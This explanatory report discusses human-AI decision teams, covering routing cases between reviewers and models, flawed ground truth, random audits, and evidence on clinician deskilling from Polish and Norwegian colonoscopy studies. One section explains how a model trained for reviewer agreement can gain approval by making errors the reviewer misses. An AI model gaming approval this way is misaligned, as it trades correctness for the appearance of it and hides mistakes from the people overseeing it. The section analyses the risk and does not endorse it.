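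People searching images tend to miss more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A radiologist who reads only referred mammograms may therefore miss a smaller share of cancers than before, and perhaps recall more healthy women. Developers who fit the router to the radiologist's old record would misjudge both rates. Bondi and colleagues' experiment can't measure the size of this effect because participants saw a balanced mix of photographs with and without animals throughout.

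### Right answers that reviewers can't supply

As in content moderation, a model can learn a reviewer's blind spot only from ground truth that is better than the reviewer's own answers. Colleagues' labels help only if colleagues make different mistakes. Suppose a panel of similar reviewers gets the same 80 subtle cases wrong as the first reviewer in the example. Scored against the panel's labels, that reviewer appears right on all 200 subtle cases. Model B, which is actually right on 180, agrees with the panel on only about 116 if its errors are independent, because it is marked wrong whenever it is right and the panel is wrong. A router trained on these labels would send every subtle case to the reviewer. The team would then be no more accurate than the reviewer alone, at 90.4%, but would appear perfect on subtle cases.

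Errors in the Serengeti labels could outweigh the measured difference in accuracy between the model and individual volunteers. Against the ground truth, which was a consensus of volunteers, the model was 97.2% accurate and individual volunteers were 96.1% accurate, a difference of 1.1 points. But in a separate comparison, volunteers' labels matched experts' labels on only 96% of photographs.

When moderators have no test that can confirm a judgment the way a biopsy confirms a diagnosis, the best available substitute may be a panel whose members know different dialects and communities, because they are less likely to all miss the same things.

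Training for a correct team decision also differs from training for the reviewer's approval because it scores the decision against ground truth. The two reward the same answers as long as the reviewer can tell right from wrong. Otherwise, training for approval can reward a model for errors the reviewer misses.

*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* shows how the two goals diverge when a model learns to agree with its reviewer, a simple form of approval. If the reviewer answers yes-or-no questions with accuracy a, and the model's errors are independent of the reviewer's, each percentage point added to the model's accuracy changes agreement by 2a − 1 points. For the first reviewer in the example, that is 0.96 points on routine cases and only 0.20 on subtle ones. On cases that a reviewer gets right only 40% of the time, it is −0.20, so a model could agree with the reviewer more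 often by becoming less accurate.

### Finding the hidden errors

The most direct check, which content moderation also needs, is a random audit that includes cases the router would never refer. A small audit can be enough when errors are common. In the example, the change of reviewer raises the error rate on routine cases from 2% to 20%. Suppose the hospital audits 20 routine cases against reliable ground truth and investigates if it finds at least two errors. It would detect the change 93% of the time and would investigate the original reviewer needlessly 6% of the time.

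Rare errors are much harder to find with an audit. In PRAIM, there were about 0.13 cancers per 1,000 examinations tagged "normal". At that rate, an audit would need about 23,000 of these examinations for a 95% chance of including at least one cancer. A programme would do better to combine smaller audits with records of interval cancers.

Mou and colleagues suggest building something similar into the router, which has its own selective-label problem. If it rarely sends cases to a tired reviewer, it can't detect when they have recovered. Deferring a few extra cases to that reviewer would provide this information. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Montreuil, Dang and colleagues (2026) study routers that learn from such partial feedback while reviewers come and go. They prove a limit on how far their method falls behind an ideal policy. In the general case, the limit per decision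 halves each time the number of decisions grows eightfold.

Auditors should judge cases without seeing the model's answer or the first reviewer's. The Serengeti participants did worse on the model's mistakes when they saw its answer, and an auditor who sees it could miss the same mistakes. Because of the prevalence effect, auditors may also overlook the few positive cases among hundreds that the model has cleared. Adding some known positives to the sample would show how many they miss.

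A hospital can also test the model alone on each kind of case before a new reviewer starts. Model B's overall accuracy of 82.0% is not very informative, but because it gets 80% of routine cases right, it needs a reviewer who is strong on those cases. Before an update, the hospital could compare the old and new models in the same way to find which kinds of cases have new errors, and warn reviewers about them.

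The evidence for these checks is mostly indirect, from simulations and from experiments on how people respond to advice. The closest example of a working audit is the second stain in van Dooijeweert and colleagues' lymph-node trial, which revealed the micrometastases that pathologists had missed.

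## Colonoscopy and other evidence on deskilling

Working with a model can change how good a reviewer is. Deskilling means that reviewers do worse unaided than they did before they started using the model. Never-skilling means that trainees who always have a model at hand don't acquire the skill. Over-reliance is a separate problem that happens while the wrong answer is on the screen, as with the radiologists who followed bad suggestions. Someone who follows bad advice today may still read well without it tomorrow, so only a test without the model can show whether they have lost a skill.

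### Four Polish clinics

The best-known test of this kind comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) inspects the bowel with a camera, mainly to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. This rate depends on how common adenomas are among the patients as well as on the doctor's skill. It therefore differs from sensitivity, which cannot be calculated because nobody knows how many patients had adenomas that the doctor missed.

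Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced a detection tool in late 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The tool switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the tool was introduced with those from the three months after, using only days when it was off. They excluded the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the tool's introduction, while the doctors were getting used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 28 years of experience on average.

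| | Before AI | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI, the detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patient differences, including age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). The researchers told The Hospitalist that a fall this large, across several centres and most of the doctors, pointed to a real change in behaviour.

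The most serious objection concerns workload. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, in comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), argued that the extra work might explain the drop. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase to the suspension of Poland's colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. That explains the increase, but the doctors may still have hurried, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. The study has no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which might have shown whether they hurried.

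In defence of their conclusion, the researchers point out that the second group of patients included more men and more people under sedation, both of which normally raise the detection rate. The patients were also slightly younger, which lowers it. The researchers add that three months is too short for such experienced doctors' skills to change much for other reasons, but it is also a short time to lose a skill built up over 28 years. They suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when the tool was off, which would be a lapse of attention rather than a lost ability.

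The last column of the table is another reason for caution. Even with the tool on, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had before it was introduced, although this difference was not significant after adjustment. If working with AI had only weakened their unaided detection, the tool should have made up for much of the loss when it was on. A change in patients or workload would have lowered detection rates both with and without the tool.

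The same numbers lead Budzyń and colleagues to suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI. A randomised trial would compare only the two later columns, where AI seems to add three percentage points. If AI use caused the AI-free rate to fall, part of that difference is not a real benefit.

The additional missed adenomas were probably not the most dangerous ones. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after), though they are too rare for the study to rule out a modest fall. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they were initially highest, which could be regression to the mean, since an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary three. In their published reply to letters about the study, the researchers describe it as hypothesis-generating and call for proper trials.

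### A Norwegian trial that found no loss

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. Across 5,013 colonoscopies from ordinary practice, the researchers measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across. Yuichi Mori worked on both this trial and the Polish study.

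| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced (100 to 1,000 past colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced (over 1,000) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The tool helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it and made no significant difference to the experienced ones. After it was removed, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, so a loss as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely. The researchers had expected the gain to last, but they found no clear evidence of learning, and the odds ratio for the inexperienced group was 1.03 after statistical modelling. Three of the seven doctors in that group did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a small effect in either direction.

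Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off once doctors stop using the tool. The measures also differ. The Polish rate counts adenomas of any size, so if doctors missed more growths but only tiny ones, the change would show up there and not in the Norwegian figures.

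Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection rates without AI held steady after an AI tool was introduced, and doctors who already had high detection rates improved faster. But doctors may improve for many reasons over three years.

There is no comparable evidence for radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, which reviewed research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The closest evidence from radiology is a mammography experiment cited by Budzyń and colleagues, in which readers detected fewer cancers when they expected AI support. Similarly, the pathologist didn't order a stain on a suspicious prostate biopsy because the tool would flag it if necessary. Expecting help changed how these people worked, but neither case shows that they had become less skilled.

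A clearer case of forgetting comes from accountancy. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026), a news report for *Nature*, describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they no longer knew how to do several routine tasks. However, this loss of skill took far longer than three months.

### Learning with a model at hand

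Lenharo also reports a randomised trial by researchers at Anthropic, in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. The group with the assistant averaged 50% on a later quiz about what they had learned, while the other group averaged 67%. The gap was particularly wide on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill they would need to review an AI's work. The trial covered a single task, so it can't show whether engineers catch up later.

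Students can also learn well from AI. In *Effects of Generative AI–Supported Virtual Reality Dental Skill Training on Learning Performance*, 123 dental students practised in virtual reality for seven days, guided either by ChatGPT or by a teacher in the room. The ChatGPT group averaged 77 on a test of operating skill, compared with 67 for the teacher group. These students still had to do the procedures themselves, whereas the coding assistant could do part of the engineers' task for them.

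Outside such trials, cause and effect are hard to separate. Surveys link heavy use of AI to weaker critical thinking, but *Borrowed or kept?* cites evidence that students less inclined to think critically turn to AI more readily.

Trainees also often can't tell when the model is wrong. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 medical students to answer 25 exam questions with correct AI explanations, plausible but misleading ones, or none. Misleading explanations significantly lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly raise it. Students' confidence after misleading explanations did not indicate whether their answers were right.

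The questions may have been too hard for the students, which might explain why even correct explanations helped so little. According to EndoAI (2026), students without explanations were right only 21% of the time, about what they would get by guessing among the five options per question.

In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), medical students gained most from AI on the cases where their own accuracy was lowest, which is the goal of training a complementary model, but they did not reliably distinguish helpful from harmful advice. Experience seems to protect people against bad advice. In research described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, experienced physicians stayed as accurate as before when an AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred to it more. All three experiments measured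 over-reliance, since participants could see the AI's advice as they worked. They suggest why never-skilling would matter, because a trainee who never develops independent judgement may remain as easy to mislead as these students were.

### What happens to practice in a blind spot

Complementary training affects some of the reviewer's skills more than others. In the thousand-case example, the team with Model B sends all 200 subtle cases to the model. The reviewer, who is right on 60% of those, never practises on them or finds out about mistakes. The reviewer still handles the 800 routine cases, and so keeps practising the skill that the team depends on. A model accurate enough to handle every case would take away practice on both kinds.

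Suppose a reviewer who stops judging a kind of case eventually loses ten percentage points of accuracy on it. The table shows what happens if the model then goes offline.

| The reviewer's recent work | Routine cases right | Subtle cases right | Unaided accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, without a model | 98% | 60% | 90.4% |
| Routine cases only, alongside Model B | 98% | 50% | 88.4% |
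| None, because a model decides everything | 88% | 50% | 80.4% |

On this count, the complementary team is much safer than full automation. But while the model is running, the team stays at 96.4% no matter how much the reviewer's skill on subtle cases declines, so the hospital would not see the loss in its results. The loss would matter if the model broke down, or if the hospital relied on this reviewer to notice that the model had started making new mistakes.

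How much a reviewer loses also depends on whether the practice was improving their skill. People need feedback to correct a blind spot, and many reviewers get very little. A radiologist who misses a cancer on a mammogram may not find out for two years, if ever. If a blind spot has survived a long career, a few more years of the same work will probably not remove it. New reviewers, however, would overcome many of their weaknesses with ordinary training. The raters who checked Gemini's answers improved over a few rounds. A model that takes over the cases a beginner handles badly could make a temporary weakness permanent.

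The workflow matters for deskilling as much as the training objective does. Reviewers would lose the same practice with Model A if the router sent it the subtle cases. With a safety net, they still judge every case and get an alert about a possible miss within seconds. They could learn more this way than they did before they had the model, if the alerts are usually right and expecting them doesn't make reviewers careless.

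### Helping now or helping someone learn

*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (Noti, Donahue and colleagues, 2025) analyses this choice mathematically. In its model, a doctor estimates each patient's risk, which is a weighted sum of test results, but may have the wrong weights in mind. An algorithm that knows the true weights chooses which tests the doctor sees, up to a fixed number.

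Let a be a test's true weight and h the weight the doctor gives it. If the test results are independent and on the same scale, each test adds to the average squared error as follows:

a² if the doctor doesn't see the test, and (a − h)² if the doctor does

A test therefore helps only if the doctor's weight is closer to the truth than zero is. Each time the doctor uses a test, h moves towards a, but h stays the same if the doctor doesn't see the test. The algorithm minimises the total error over all future patients, with each patient counting δ times as much as the one before. Later patients therefore count almost as much as the present one when δ is near 1, and hardly at all when it is near 0.

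In the paper's example, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15. Test 1 is the most informative, but the doctor greatly overrates it. Showing the doctor this test adds 0.25 to the error on the first patient, while leaving it out adds 0.09. Suppose the doctor learns a test's true weight after using it once, and all patients count equally.

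| Tests the doctor sees | Error, patient 1 | Error, each later patient | Total, 2 patients | Total, 3 patients | Total, 10 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.2525 | 0 | 0.2525 | 0.2525 | 0.2525 |
| Tests 2 and 3 | 0.0925 | 0.09 | 0.1825 | 0.2725 | 0.9025 |

The algorithm should hide test 1 if there are only one or two patients. With three or more, it does better to show the test from the start and accept the early mistake.

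Noti and colleagues prove that at least one optimal plan shows the doctor the same tests for every patient, so the algorithm never needs to start with familiar tests and introduce harder ones later. They also prove that the algorithm should choose more informative tests as it gives more weight to future patients or as the doctor learns faster. In the example, showing test 1 adds 0.16 to the error on the first patient and reduces the error on each later patient by 0.09, so it is worthwhile if δ is above 0.64. If the doctor corrected only a tenth of the remaining misjudgement with each use, δ would have to be above about 0.90. Since δ can also represent the chance that the doctor will still be there for the next patient, a hospital with high staff turnover has less reason to teach its doctors.

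Complementary training in its usual form corresponds to a δ of zero. It fits the model to the reviewer's present errors and puts no value on correcting them. The comparison is limited because Noti and colleagues assume that using a test always teaches the doctor its true weight, whereas real reviewers often get no feedback. Skills in their model also never fade, so it describes never-skilling better than deskilling. If unused skills did fade, the best plan might have to return to them from time to time.

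Their algorithm also can't make the estimate itself, so it depends entirely on the doctor's understanding. A routed team can instead rely on Model B, which is right on 90% of subtle cases. Teaching the reviewer would therefore improve the team's decisions only if the reviewer became better than the model on at least some recognisable group of those cases. Otherwise, the reason to teach the reviewer is to have a backup or someone who can check the model.

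### Keeping reviewers in practice

Mori told Lenharo that deskilling has no established solution yet. Most proposed remedies have been tested, if at all, for their effect on over-reliance rather than on unaided skill.

In a letter that shares the Polish study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend regular, deliberate periods with the AI tool switched off, in routine work or simulation, and separate records of how doctors perform with and without it. They argue that it isn't necessarily harmful for doctors to practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, as long as they keep the skills they need when the tool fails or misleads them.

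The Polish results give some reason to doubt this remedy. The doctors were already working without the tool in 47% of colonoscopies in the second period. If AI caused the drop, that much unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Practice with tests and feedback might work better than just turning the tool off, but the study didn't include that.

Reviewers who decide before they see the model's answer at least have to judge every case themselves. Readers in the MASAI screening trial and pathologists in the English prostate study worked in this order, but neither study tested how well they performed without the model afterwards.

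For a complementary team, the most natural remedy would be to have the reviewer practice on cases in the blind spot and then see the right answers. In the thousand-case example, the router could show the reviewer 20 of the 200 subtle cases while still using Model B's answer for the decision. The team's accuracy would stay the same, but the reviewer would spend time judging 20 more cases. The reviewer would get about eight of them wrong and could learn from those mistakes. Model B would also get about two of the 20 wrong, so the feedback should come from a biopsy or an expert panel where possible. The hospital could also use these cases to measure the reviewer's unaided skill regularly and check whether the blind spot the model was trained around is still there.
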